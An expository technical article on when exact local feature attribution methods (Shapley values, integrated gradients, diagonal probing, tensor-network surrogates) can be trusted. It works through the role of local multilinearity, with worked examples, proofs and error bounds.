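# Local multilinearity of neural networks: when exact local feature attribution can be trusted

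## What local multilinearity means and why attribution methods rely on it

Feature attribution divides a model's prediction for one input among the features of that input. If a pricing model predicts a price for a house that is 40,000 above that of a typical one, an attribution splits the 40,000 into a part for floor area, a part for location and so on. A widely used method is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. Its main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Exact Shapley values for $n$ features need the model's output for every subset of the features, which means $2^n$ outputs. That is 1,024 outputs for ten features and over a million for twenty. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes exact evaluation as generally infeasible beyond twenty features.

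Most of this computation is unnecessary if the model is multilinear, meaning that its output changes linearly with each feature when the others are held fixed. Trained neural networks are not multilinear in general, but Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2025), in *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, report that they often come close enough near a given input. How far one can trust the faster methods depends on whether this holds for the particular model and input.

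### The basic terms, on a function of two features

Take $f(a,b) = 2a + 3b + 4ab$ as the model. The query point is the input whose prediction one wants to explain, here $a = b = 1$. The baseline is a reference input that supplies a feature's value when the feature counts as absent, here $a = b = 0$. A coalition is a set of features that keep their query-point values while the rest take baseline values. The masked game is the table of outputs over all coalitions, for one query point and one baseline:

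| Coalition | Input $(a,b)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0) | 2 |
| b | (0, 1) | 3 |
| a and b | (1, 1) | 9 |

A feature's Shapley value is its marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which features can enter. When $a$ enters first it raises the output from 0 to 2, and when it enters second it raises the output from 3 to 9. The average of 2 and 6 is 4. For $b$ the contributions are 3 and 7, so its Shapley value is 5. The two values add up to 9, the whole difference between query point and baseline, a property known as completeness. For $n$ features, with $N$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the entry of the table for coalition $S$, the formula in Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, is

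$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before feature $i$.

The pairwise interaction of $a$ and $b$ is their joint effect minus their separate effects, which is $9 - 2 - 3 + 0 = 4$, the coefficient of $ab$. With more features, the pairwise Shapley interaction index averages this four-term difference over coalitions of the remaining features. The Shapley values above split the interaction evenly, so $a$ gets $2 + 2 = 4$ and $b$ gets $3 + 2 = 5$.

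All of these numbers depend on the baseline. If the baseline is $(1,0)$ instead, feature $a$ no longer changes between the baseline and the query point, so $a$ gets 0 and $b$ gets $9 - 2 = 7$. Some methods avoid a single baseline and average the model over the data that share the known feature values, but this can give non-zero attributions to features the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi applied this approach to a linear model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, and all seven received non-zero attributions, whereas they received zero with a baseline.

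Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses slopes in place of coalitions. The method follows the straight line from baseline $x'$ to query point $x$, averages the gradient along it, and multiplies by the distance each feature travels:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

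In the example, the slope in $a$ is $2 + 4b$, which averages 4 along the line, and the slope in $b$ is $3 + 4a$, which averages 5. These averages match the Shapley values. The gradient at the query point alone would give 6 and 7, a total of 13 for a change of 9, because it counts the interaction twice. Sundararajan and colleagues say their method needs 20 to 300 calls to the network.

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs and explained in the network's place. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call it an explanation model and show that several attribution methods share one additive form, a constant plus one number for each feature present. In the example, the additive surrogate that uses the Shapley values is $4z_a + 5z_b$, where $z_a$ and $z_b$ are 1 for a present feature and 0 for an absent one. It is correct when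 both features are present but predicts 4 for $a$ alone, where the true output is 2. A surrogate with a product term, $2z_a + 3z_b + 4z_az_b$, reproduces all four rows of the table.

### What makes a function multilinear

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, define a multilinear function as a sum of coefficients times products of distinct features,

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{T\subseteq N}c_T\prod_{j\in T}x_j,$$

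with one coefficient $c_T$ for each set $T$ of features. No feature appears squared or to any higher power. Their running example is a firm's spending on an imported good, which is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The function is far from linear, since all three can move at once and multiply one another's effects, but with any two of them fixed the spending is proportional to the third.

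For twice-differentiable functions on a box (all inputs whose features each lie between the baseline value and the query-point value) there is an equivalent condition on curvature:

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}=0\quad\text{for every feature } i \text{, everywhere in the box.}$$

One direction is immediate, because differentiating a product of distinct features twice with respect to the same feature gives zero. For the other direction, a zero second derivative in $x_1$ means the function has the form $\alpha + \beta x_1$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the other features. Both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are affine in $x_2$ (linear plus a constant), and repeating the step for each feature produces the sum of products. Mixed derivatives such as $\partial^2 f/\partial a\,\partial b$ can be arbitrarily large.

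The condition has to hold across the whole region, not only at a single point. For example, the second derivative of $a^3$ is zero at $a=0$ but nonzero everywhere else. Whether a function is multilinear also depends on which variables count as features. Substituting $a=u+v$ and $b=u-v$ into the multilinear function $ab$ gives $u^2-v^2$, which is not multilinear in $u$ and $v$.

### How the structure saves model outputs

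To find the Shapley value of $a$ for a multilinear function, we move every other feature a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the query point, then subtract the output with $a$ absent from the output with $a$ present. The Shapley value is the integral of this difference from $t=0$ to $t=1$. In the example, the difference is $f(1,t)-f(0,t)=2+4t$, and its integral is $2+2=4$. With $n$ features, the difference is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $n-1$, so evaluating it at $n$ values of $t$ determines it.

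If we draw $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and include each feature other than $a$ with probability $t$, the resulting coalition has the same distribution as the set of features that come before $a$ in a random order. The Shapley value averages over this distribution. For a given $t$, a multilinear function's average output over these coalitions equals its output when those features are a fraction $t$ of the way from their baseline values to their actual values. A few intermediate points can therefore replace the whole table of coalition outputs. Computing two outputs at each of $n$ values of $t$, for each of $n$ features, takes $2n^2$ evaluations. That is 200 instead of 1,024 for ten features, and 800 instead of 1,048,576 for twenty.

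Heidari and colleagues use this probe, but the final step of their printed algorithm applies the Shapley formula's ordering weights to the polynomial's coefficients instead of to the marginal contributions. In the example, this gives $\tfrac12\cdot 2+\tfrac12\cdot 4=3$ for $a$ instead of 4. *TN-SHAP-G*, a follow-up by Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), uses the integral, which gives the right answer.

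The drawback is that the probe evaluates the function in the interior of the box, where the masked game has no entries. With the same baseline and query point as before, $a^2b$ has the same masked game as $ab$, because squaring $a$ changes nothing at the corners of the box. The output is 1 for both features together and 0 otherwise, so each feature has a Shapley value of ½. The probe gives ½ for $a$ but ⅓ for $b$, so its attributions sum to ⅚ instead of 1. Integrated gradients gives ⅔ for $a$ and ⅓ for $b$, which sum to 1 but no longer match the Shapley values.

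Every masked game has a multilinear extension, the unique multilinear function on the unit cube that agrees with the game at every corner, even if the network is not multilinear inside the box. For $a^2b$, the extension is $z_az_b$. Heidari and Rabusseau fit their surrogate to this extension, using the coalition indicators as inputs instead of the raw feature values, so the network need not be multilinear. Their method does require that a compact surrogate can reproduce the masked game from far fewer than $2^n$ queries. The assumption of local multilinearity matters for methods that move features to intermediate values, either in the network or in a surrogate.

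### Multilinearity is not the same as low interaction order

Interaction order is the number of features in a joint effect that smaller groups of features do not account for. Low interaction order and multilinearity can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them because both make a function "simple". The function $a^2+b^2$ has interaction order one, because neither feature changes the effect of the other, but it is not multilinear, because it is curved in each feature. The product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ is linear in each feature and has interaction order ten. With a baseline of zeros and a query point of ones, every coalition of fewer than ten features gives an output of zero, so a surrogate restricted to single features and pairs has no term for the effect.

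Multilinearity makes Shapley values easy to compute for a function that one can already evaluate, while low interaction order makes the function itself easier to learn because it has fewer coefficients. A general multilinear function of ten features has 1,024 coefficients, but one with no interactions above pairs has $1+10+45=56$. The remedy also depends on which property is missing. Giving a surrogate $a^2$ and $b^2$ as inputs turns the first function into a plain sum, but transforming features one at a time cannot split the ten-way product into lower-order terms.

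Sun and Sundararajan proved that integrated gradients and Shapley values still agree when the curvature involves one feature alone, as in $a^2+b^2$. The two methods can disagree when the curvature in one feature depends on another, as in $a^2b$.

### The claim about neural networks

Heidari and colleagues write that neural networks are not globally multilinear but are "often locally close enough". They say their method works best in a small neighbourhood of the query point, when the local function has low effective interaction order, and after a feature map (a transformation of one feature at a time) has smoothed the local behaviour. They say it can perform poorly where activations saturate or where the function has sharp regime changes. In those cases, they found that richer feature maps, a smaller neighbourhood or a surrogate of higher rank, which has more capacity to represent joint effects,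 solved the problem.

Saturation means that a unit or output has stopped responding to further change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises linearly until $x=1$ and is flat after that. At a query point of $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though the output has risen by 1 from the baseline at $x=0$. The second derivative is zero everywhere except at $x=1$, where it does not exist, so the curvature condition in its differentiable form would not detect the bend. The bend is a simple example of a regime change, a boundary at which the network switches from one local behaviour to another.

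The claim reports experience rather than a proven result. It appears among the practical remarks on a set of experiments with small networks and tabular data of eight to ten features, and no theorem about trained networks supports it. Heidari and colleagues published the work in the peer-reviewed 2026 proceedings of AISTATS, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, but the remark is still not a measurement. They gauge local multilinearity by the surrogate's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, over a group of nearby inputs. Because each feature passes through a learned curve before it reaches the multilinear part, a high $R^2$ supports only the weaker claim that the network is close to multilinear in suitably transformed features. A low $R^2$ is ambiguous because it could come from curvature or from joint effects that exceed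 the surrogate's capacity.

"Close enough" also needs a tolerance. Heidari and colleagues show that if a surrogate is within $\varepsilon$ of the network on every coalition, its Shapley values are within $2\varepsilon$ of the true ones. In the example, where $a$ gets 4 and $b$ gets 5, an $\varepsilon$ below ¼ guarantees that $b$ still ranks above $a$. Someone who needs the amounts themselves may need a much smaller $\varepsilon$.

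For a particular model and input, the decision comes down to these questions, in this order:

1. Does the attribution method need the network to be multilinear, or only its masked game?
2. Which query point and baseline are in play, and how large a region does the method probe between or around them?
3. In what form should the features enter, and on what scale should one explain the output?
4. How far does the output bend as each feature moves alone across that region?
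5. How many features act jointly, and how strongly?
6. Does any part of the region lie in saturation or across a regime change?
7. Does the fitted surrogate reproduce the network's outputs on coalitions that played no part in the fitting, to within the error that the use allows?

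## What must be true for each attribution method to be exact

An attribution method is exact here when it returns the Shapley values of the masked game with no error beyond rounding. Whether the network has to be multilinear for this depends on which inputs the method evaluates. A method that evaluates only coalitions, which are the corners of the box, gives the same answer however the network behaves between them. Integrated gradients and diagonal probing (which moves all the other features a fraction $t$ of the way) evaluate points inside the box, so they require stronger conditions on the network. A surrogate that serves several query points also requires stronger conditions, because each query point has its own box.

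### Owen's extension and the methods that stay at the corners

The game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced the multilinear extension in 1972. For a masked game $v$ it is

$$\tilde v(z)=\sum_{S\subseteq N}v(S)\prod_{j\in S}z_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-z_j),$$

where $z_j$ runs from 0 (feature $j$ absent) to 1 (feature $j$ present). If each feature joins a coalition independently with probability $z_j$, the two products together are the probability of drawing exactly $S$, so $\tilde v(z)$ is an expected output.

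Only one multilinear function matches the game at every corner. The difference between two such functions would be zero at every corner and affine along each edge, so it would be zero along every edge. The same argument then shows that it is zero on the faces, and then in the interior.

The Shapley value is an integral along the diagonal of the extension, in the form that Heidari and Rabusseau take from Owen:

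$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial\tilde v}{\partial z_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

Shapley values are integrated gradients applied to the network's multilinear extension instead of the network itself. However curved a network is, it has such an extension and therefore Shapley values, but the network may differ from its extension inside the box.

With baseline $(1,0)$ and query point $(2,1)$, the function $a^2b$ outputs 0 for the empty coalition and for $a$ alone, 1 for $b$ alone and 4 for both. Its multilinear extension is therefore $z_b+3z_az_b$, while the function in the same coordinates is $(1+z_a)^2z_b$. With $b$ present and $a$ halfway, the extension gives 2.5 and the function gives 2.25. A method that enumerates coalitions, or fits a surrogate to them, never evaluates the function at this halfway point.

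A surrogate of the masked game must have enough capacity to reproduce the game's outputs. Heidari and Rabusseau use a tensor network, which stores the table of $2^n$ outputs as a set of small arrays joined by links of limited width. For any split of the features into groups $A$ and $B$, the outputs can be written as a matrix with a row for each coalition within $A$ and a column for each coalition within $B$. They prove that a tensor network can reproduce the table only if the rank of this matrix is at most the product of the widths of the links between the two groups.

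An additive game has rank at most 2 across any split. The product $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ with a baseline of zeros has rank 1, because only one entry of its table is nonzero. So the ten-way product is among the easiest games for a tensor network to represent, even though no surrogate restricted to pairs can represent it exactly. But this low rank doesn't necessarily make the nonzero entry easy to find from a few sampled coalitions.

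### Sampling estimators on games of low order

Estimators that sample coalitions also stay at the corners, so curvature cannot harm them. In general they have sampling error, but on games of low interaction order they can be exact after very few model outputs. Write a game with nothing above pairwise interactions as

$$v(S)=m_0+\sum_{i\in S}m_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq S}m_{ij}.$$

The Shapley value divides every interaction equally among the features involved, as Heidari and colleagues state for interactions of any order. Here it gives $\phi_i=m_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}m_{ij}$.

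Permutation sampling adds the features one at a time in a random order and records how much each one changes the output. If the game has no interactions, every order gives the same contributions, so a single order is exact and requires $n+1$ outputs. If interactions are at most pairwise, feature $i$ receives $m_i$ plus the whole of $m_{ij}$ for every $j$ that came before it. In the reversed order, it receives $m_i$ plus the whole of $m_{ij}$ for every $j that originally came after it. The average of these two contributions is exactly $\phi_i$. The two orders share the empty and full coalitions, so together they require $2n$ outputs.

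Kernel SHAP, the regression estimator of Lundberg and Lee, fits an additive surrogate to sampled coalitions by weighted least squares, with the attributions constrained to sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. On an additive game the surrogate fits perfectly, and Kernel SHAP is exact once the sampled coalitions determine the $n$ attributions, which again requires $n+1$ outputs. On a game with pairwise interactions, the result depends on which coalitions are sampled. For example, for the product $ab$ with baseline zero, a regression that includes $\{a\}$ but not $\{b\}$ attributes the whole output to $b$ and zero to $a$.

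Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, at equal weight, removes this error. For any game with nothing above pairs,

$$v(S)-v(N\setminus S)=\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-\sum_{i\notin S}\phi_i.$$

The equality holds because an interaction within $S$ counts once on the left with a plus sign, an interaction within the complement counts once with a minus sign, and an interaction between the two cancels. On the right, the members' equal shares of each interaction add up to the same amounts. The constraint on the sum of the attributions makes the surrogate antisymmetric about its midpoint, so the part of the data that is the same for a coalition and its complement adds only a constant to the squared error. The regression therefore depends only on the differences above, which the Shapley values match exactly. The regression is exact once the pairs determine all the attributions, which again takes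 at least $2n$ outputs.

Both results hold only up to order two. In the game of $abc$ with a baseline of zeros, each feature has a Shapley value of ⅓. The order $a,b,c$ gives the whole output to $c$, and the reverse gives it to $a$, so the average is ½, 0 and ½. Averaging over more pairs of orders brings the estimate back towards ⅓, but only as a sampling average. A quick check is to compute the attributions again with a different order and its reverse, which must give identical results on a game of order two. If the results differ by more than rounding error, higher interactions are present, though matching results do not rule them out.

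One can also combine sampling with a proxy for the game. Heidari and Rabusseau mention schemes that fit such a proxy and then correct for its residual, which makes the Shapley estimates unbiased. The Shapley value of a sum of games is the sum of their Shapley values, so if the proxy has captured all interactions above order two, running one feature ordering and its reverse on the residual gives exact values.

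### Integrated gradients

Sun and Sundararajan compare integrated gradients and Shapley values under the names economists use for them. Integrated gradients is the Aumann–Shapley method. Shapley values with a baseline are the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the $n!$ routes that follow the edges of the box and change one feature at a time. They prove that the two methods agree for every choice of endpoints if and only if the function has the form

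$$f(x)=\text{a multilinear function}+f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n),$$

where each $f_i$ can be any curve. A function of the second kind, a sum of curves in single features, is called additively separable.

The "if" half can be proved directly. On the additively separable part, feature $i$ receives the same amount, $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x_i')$, along every path from baseline to query point. On the multilinear part, the slope in feature $i$ does not depend on $x_i$, so the slope times $x_i-x_i'$ equals the output with $i$ present minus the output with $i$ absent. The average of that difference along the straight line from baseline to query point is the Shapley value, by the same random-coalition argument that justifies diagonal probing.

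Their example of a firm that buys an imported good applies the theorem to three features. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the foreign price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying the final gradient by each change gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5, although spending rose by only 86. Because spending is the product of the three features, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give 8.58, 62.33 and 15.08, which add up to 86.

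Sun and Sundararajan prove the "if" half from axioms, which takes longer but gives a more general result. They consider methods that meet three conditions: the attributions for a sum of functions are the sums of the attributions for each function, a feature that has no effect between the endpoints gets zero, and a feature whose increase can only raise the output never gets a negative attribution. On multilinear functions, every such method averages the change in output when a feature is added, with some weighting over the orders in which features can be added. This holds even if the method is defined by a curved path between the endpoints. Only one method remains if it must also treat features alike and be unaffected by changes of unit and zero point. Integrated gradients and Shapley values therefore give the same attributions for a multilinear network and differ only in how they are computed.

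For the "only if" half, take two features and draw the box with $a$ on the horizontal axis and $b$ on the vertical. By Stokes' theorem, the gap between the two attributions to $b$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_b-\phi_b=\frac12\left[\iint_{\text{above diagonal}}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}\;-\iint_{\text{below diagonal}}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a\,\partial b}\right].$$

If the methods agree on every rectangle, the two integrals are equal on every rectangle. We can subtract the equalities for the two half-size rectangles along a rectangle's diagonal from the equality for the whole rectangle. This shows that the mixed derivative has the same integral over the upper-left quarter as over the lower-right quarter. Shrinking the rectangle then shows that the mixed derivative does not change in the direction from one quarter to the other. Since this holds for rectangles of every shape, the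 mixed derivative is constant, so $f=k\,ab+f_1(a)+f_2(b)$. (Sun and Sundararajan step the equality across the plane instead of shrinking the rectangle.) With more features, the argument applies to two at a time, and the condition becomes $\partial^3f/\partial x_i^2\partial x_j=0$ for all $i\ne j$.

The two methods must agree for every choice of endpoints, because agreement at one query point and one baseline does not show that the network is multilinear there. For example, $a^2b+ab^2$ is outside the class, but from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ both methods attribute 1 to each feature, because the function is symmetric in $a$ and $b$. With the same baseline and the query point $(1,2)$, the Shapley values are 3 and 3, while integrated gradients gives 8/3 and 10/3.

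The theorem also determines how fast the two methods separate as the query point moves away from the baseline. Let $h_i=x_i-x_i'$ and expand a smooth $f$ around the baseline. The linear terms are harmless. Among the quadratic terms, $h_i^2$ is additively separable and $h_ih_j$ is multilinear, so the methods agree on all of them. The first terms on which they can disagree are cubic, of the form $h_i^2h_j$. On such a term integrated gradients gives ⅔ to $i$ and ⅓ to $j$, whereas the Shapley value splits it evenly. Collecting these differences with their Taylor coefficients gives

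$$\mathrm{IG}_i-\phi_i=\frac1{12}\sum_{j\ne i}h_ih_j\left(h_i\frac{\partial^3f}{\partial x_i^2\partial x_j}-h_j\frac{\partial^3f}{\partial x_i\partial x_j^2}\right)+\text{terms of fourth order}.$$

Halving the distance to the baseline therefore divides the gap between integrated gradients and the Shapley value by about eight. For $a^2b$ with baseline $(1,1)$ and query point $(2,2)$, the output rises by 7. Integrated gradients attributes 4.67 of this rise to $a$, and the Shapley value attributes 4.5. Moving the query point to $(1.5,1.5)$ halves the distance and reduces the gap from 0.167 to 0.021.

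This rule requires smoothness, and ReLU networks are not smooth. Within a linear region the network is affine and all the methods agree, but at a bend the gap between methods may shrink no faster than the change in output. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$ with a baseline at $(0,0)$, which lies on the bend, and a query point at $(h,h)$. Integrated gradients gives $2h$ and $-h$, while the Shapley values are $1.5h$ and $-0.5h$. The gap for each feature is $0.5h$, half the total change in output, however small $h$ is. Moving the baseline closer to the query point helps only once the box between them no longer contains the bend.

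### Diagonal probing

For feature $i$, diagonal probing integrates the difference

$$G_i(t)=f(i\text{ present, others at }t)-f(i\text{ absent, others at }t),$$

with the other features a fraction $t$ of the way to the query point. If the fitted polynomial is $c_0+c_1t+\dots+c_{n-1}t^{n-1}$, the integral is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\frac{c_s}{s+1}.$$

For a multilinear function, $c_s$ is the sum of all interactions between $i$ and exactly $s$ other features. Each interaction is shared equally among its $s+1$ members, so $c_s$ is divided by $s+1$. Comparing the function with $i$ present and absent is essential because values on the diagonal alone do not determine a multilinear function uniquely. For example, the functions $a$ and $b$ are equal everywhere on the diagonal. Heidari and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the values at $n+1$ points on the diagonal are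 enough.

The paper's printed algorithm applies ordering weights meant for marginal contributions to these coefficients, which are interactions. For example, with two features and $f=b$, the probe for $b$ is the constant 1, so $c_0=1$ and $c_1=0$. Both weights are ½, so the algorithm gives $b$ an attribution of ½ instead of 1.

The version with the AISTATS 2026 notice corrects the paper's equation for the probe. It adds a factor so that each other feature enters as $t$ times "present" plus 1 times "absent". Multiplying out then produces one term for each coalition, with $t$ raised to the coalition's size. For $f=b$ the probe becomes $1+t$, and the attribution is $½+½=1$. The algorithm in the same version omits the factor, so an implementation that follows it still returns ½. On an additive function of $n$ features, this omission divides every attribution by $n$. The ranking of the features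 and the cosine similarity to the true attributions stay the same, so only a check on the sum or the absolute amounts would reveal the error.

With the correct formula, probing is exact on multilinear functions. It is also exact on additively separable ones, because subtracting the output with $i$ absent from the output with $i$ present cancels the terms that depend on the other features. The class of functions on which probing is exact for every choice of endpoints is no wider than the class for integrated gradients. When two features move, probing averages the difference $f(i\text{ present})-f(i\text{ absent})$ over the whole segment between the other feature's two end values, instead of averaging it over just those two values. The two averages agree on every segment only if the difference is a straight line in the other feature.

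For $a^2b$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the method gives a wrong answer for $b$, and that answer depends on the choice of nodes. The probe for $b$ is $t^2$, but with two features the method assumes the probe is a straight line and evaluates it at two points. These are usually the Chebyshev nodes (a standard choice for stable interpolation), here about 0.146 and 0.854. The line through $t^2$ at these points integrates to 0.375, while $t^2$ itself integrates to ⅓.

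| Method | Attributions for $ab$ | Attributions for $a^2b$ | Sum for $a^2b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from all coalitions | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 |
| One order and its reverse | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½, ½ | ⅔, ⅓ | 1 |
| Diagonal probing, two Chebyshev nodes | ½, ½ | 0.5, 0.375 | 0.875 |

Using $a^2$ as the feature instead of $a$ makes the function multilinear, and all four methods then agree. The Shapley values do not change under any such order-preserving transformation of single features, as long as the baseline is transformed too.

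If the attributions from probing don't add up to the total change, that is a sign that probing has failed, and it is easy to check. The same check can't test for multilinearity with integrated gradients, because those attributions always add up to the total. Probing can also pass by luck. The function $a^2b-ab^2$ is zero at all four corners of the same box, so both Shapley values are zero. Probing with exact integration gives ⅙ and −⅙, and integrated gradients gives ⅓ and −⅓. Both pairs correctly sum to zero. A better test is to evaluate $G_i$ at one more node than the fit needs. If the extra value differs from the fitted polynomial by more than rounding error, the function is not multilinear.

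For pairwise interactions, the method compares four outputs instead of two, one for each combination of the two features being present or absent, and fits a polynomial of degree at most $n-2$. The division by $s+1$ is the same. For a tensor-network surrogate, Heidari and colleagues reduce the four evaluations to one by inserting the difference between "present" and "absent" as if it were an input. This does not work for an ordinary network, because the difference does not correspond to any value of the feature.

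Computing only the integral requires fewer nodes. Gauss–Legendre integration with $m$ nodes is exact for polynomials of degree up to $2m-1$, so $n/2$ nodes (rounded up) are enough instead of the usual $n$. For ten features, this reduces the number of outputs from 200 to 100. If no interaction involves more than two features, $G_i$ is a straight line and the single node $t=½$ is enough, which requires $2n$ outputs for all features. But using one order and its reverse also requires $2n$ outputs in this case, and doesn't require the network to be multilinear. Probing a network directly therefore justifies the extra assumption only when interactions of three or more features matter.

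### One surrogate for several inputs, and baselines that stand for averages

A surrogate that takes coalition indicators as inputs describes only one query point, so Heidari and Rabusseau train a new one for each input graph they explain. Heidari and colleagues instead apply a feature map to the feature values, give the result to their surrogate, and use the same surrogate for 100 neighbouring inputs. This spreads the computation needed for fitting over those inputs, but it again places a requirement on the network.

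Suppose the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the query points are $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$. The masked game of $a^2b$ is zero except for the full coalition, where it is 1 for the first query point and 4 for the second. A multilinear surrogate can fit each game exactly, but a shared surrogate $c\,ab$ would need both $c=1$ and $2c=4$, which is impossible. With a single query point, each feature takes only two values, which a straight line always fits. A third value can reveal curvature even though the surrogate is never evaluated inside any box. Exactness for a group of inputs therefore requires the network to be multilinear in the transformed features at all the corners involved.

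The feature map must also send each feature's baseline value to zero. This type of surrogate marks a feature as absent by setting its transformed value to zero, so otherwise an absent feature would not match the network's baseline. Subtracting the map's value at the baseline from its output guarantees this.

Some users want to represent absent features by averaging the model's output over the data, but use each feature's mean as the baseline because this takes less computation. If the model is multilinear and the absent features are independent of one another, the output at the mean equals the mean output, so the shortcut is exact. Correlation between absent features can make it inexact even for a multilinear model. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often, the average of $ab$ is ½, but its value at the means is ¼.

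### How far small errors spread

In practice a surrogate matches the game only approximately. If its output is within $e$ of the network's on every coalition, each Shapley value is wrong by at most $2e$, because a marginal contribution is the difference of two outputs and the Shapley value averages these differences with positive weights that add up to 1. An interaction index of order $k$ averages signed sums of $2^k$ outputs, so its error is at most $2^ke$, which is $4e$ for pairs and $8e$ for triples. Heidari and Rabusseau prove both bounds, and neither can be improved without further assumptions. For example, if the surrogate is too high by $e$ on every coalition that contains $i$ and too low by $e$ on all others, the Shapley value of $i$ is wrong by exactly $2e$.

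The attributions sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, and the error of that difference is also at most $2e$, so the attributions cannot all be off by $2e$ in the same direction. If the surrogate is correct on the empty and full coalitions, the attribution errors sum to zero.

The worst case is also far from typical. If the errors on different coalitions were independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in a feature's Shapley value in a ten-feature game would have a standard deviation of about $0.22\sigma$. About 86 per cent of the variance would come from four coalitions: the empty one, the feature alone, all the others without it, and the full one. A surrogate's accuracy on very small and very large coalitions therefore matters much more than its accuracy on medium-sized ones, even though nearly all coalitions are medium-sized.

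For the same reason, an average measure such as $R^2$ gives only a weak guarantee. With ten features, an $R^2$ of 0.99 over all 1,024 coalitions means the root-mean-square error is a tenth of the standard deviation of the outputs. Depending on how the errors are distributed across coalitions, a Shapley value can still be wrong by up to about 0.69 of that standard deviation. Heidari and Rabusseau find that accuracy on higher-order interactions can suffer even when $R^2$ on held-out coalitions is high, which fits the faster growth of the bound with $k$.

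A similar bound holds for diagonal probing when the network is only nearly multilinear. Let $e$ now be the largest gap between the network and its multilinear extension anywhere in the box. Each probe is a difference of two outputs, so its error is at most $2e$. Integrating the polynomial through the Chebyshev nodes averages the probes with positive weights, so the attributions are also within $2e$ of the Shapley values.

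Integrated gradients has no such protection, because a small change to a function can change its slope a lot. Suppose we add the ripple $e\sin(\omega(a-b))$ to a function of two features, with $(0,0)$ as the baseline and $(1,1)$ as the query point. The outputs change by at most $e$, so the Shapley values change by at most $2e$. But integrated gradients follows the diagonal $a=b$, where the ripple is zero and its slope in $a$ is $e\omega$, so it adds $e\omega$ to the attribution of $a$ and subtracts $e\omega$ from that of $b$. With $e=0.01$ and $\omega=100$, each attribution shifts by 1.

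## Choosing the region in which the model has to be simple

Multilinearity has to hold "near the query point", which means a different region for each method. Suppose a model has ten features, each rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. The baseline is the mean, and the query point lies one standard deviation from it in every feature.

| Method | Inputs it evaluates | Distance reached from the query point |
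|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the query point | 0 |
| Local linear fit, noise of 0.1 per feature | a ball around the query point | about 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | the straight line to the baseline | 3.2 |
| Shapley values from coalitions | the corners of the box | 3.2 |
| Diagonal probing | for each feature, two parallel lines on opposite faces of the box | 3.2 |
| Shapley values averaged over background data | the corners of one box per background row | about 4.5 for a typical row |

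Testing a model inside a small ball around the query point does not show how it behaves across a box that reaches to a distant baseline. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ equals $a+b-1$ everywhere within a distance of 0.7 from the query point $(1,1)$, so a linear surrogate fits perfectly there and gives each feature a slope of 1. But starting from the baseline $(0,0)$, changing either feature alone to 1 has no effect, while changing both raises the output by 1. The effect across the box is therefore entirely an interaction, and each feature's Shapley value is ½.

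The training data also barely cover the box. If the ten features are independent and normally distributed, about 34 per cent of rows lie between the mean and one standard deviation above it on any one feature, but only about one row in 47,000 does so on all ten. Training therefore does little to directly constrain the network inside the box, so a good fit to the data is weak evidence that the network is simple there.

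### How local the tensor-network experiments were

Heidari and colleagues standardise all features and fit each surrogate to two sets of network outputs. One set comes from 50 to 100 random inputs, with Gaussian noise of 0.1 standard deviations in each feature. The other comes from about $2n^2$ probes that scale features towards zero, which is the training mean after standardisation. With ten features, the Chebyshev nodes run from $t=0.006$ to $t=0.994$, so the probes extend almost to the mean.

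With $n$ standardised features, the root-mean-square distance of a row from the mean is $\sqrt n$, and the root-mean-square distance of the noise from its centre is $0.1\sqrt n$. The probes therefore reach about ten times as far as the noise for any $n$. On the Diabetes dataset, which has ten features, the probes supply 200 of the roughly 290 outputs used for fitting.

Each surrogate then covers a cohort of 100 nearest neighbours. The Diabetes dataset has 442 rows, so a cohort is 23 per cent of the dataset, or 28 per cent of the 353 rows outside the test set. Heidari and colleagues do not state which rows the neighbours come from or how far away they are. If the features were independent and normally distributed, the hundredth nearest of 442 rows would lie about 3.7 standard deviations from a typical query point, further than the dataset's mean is from that point. Correlation between the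 real features brings neighbours closer, but a cohort containing about a quarter of the dataset still covers a large region.

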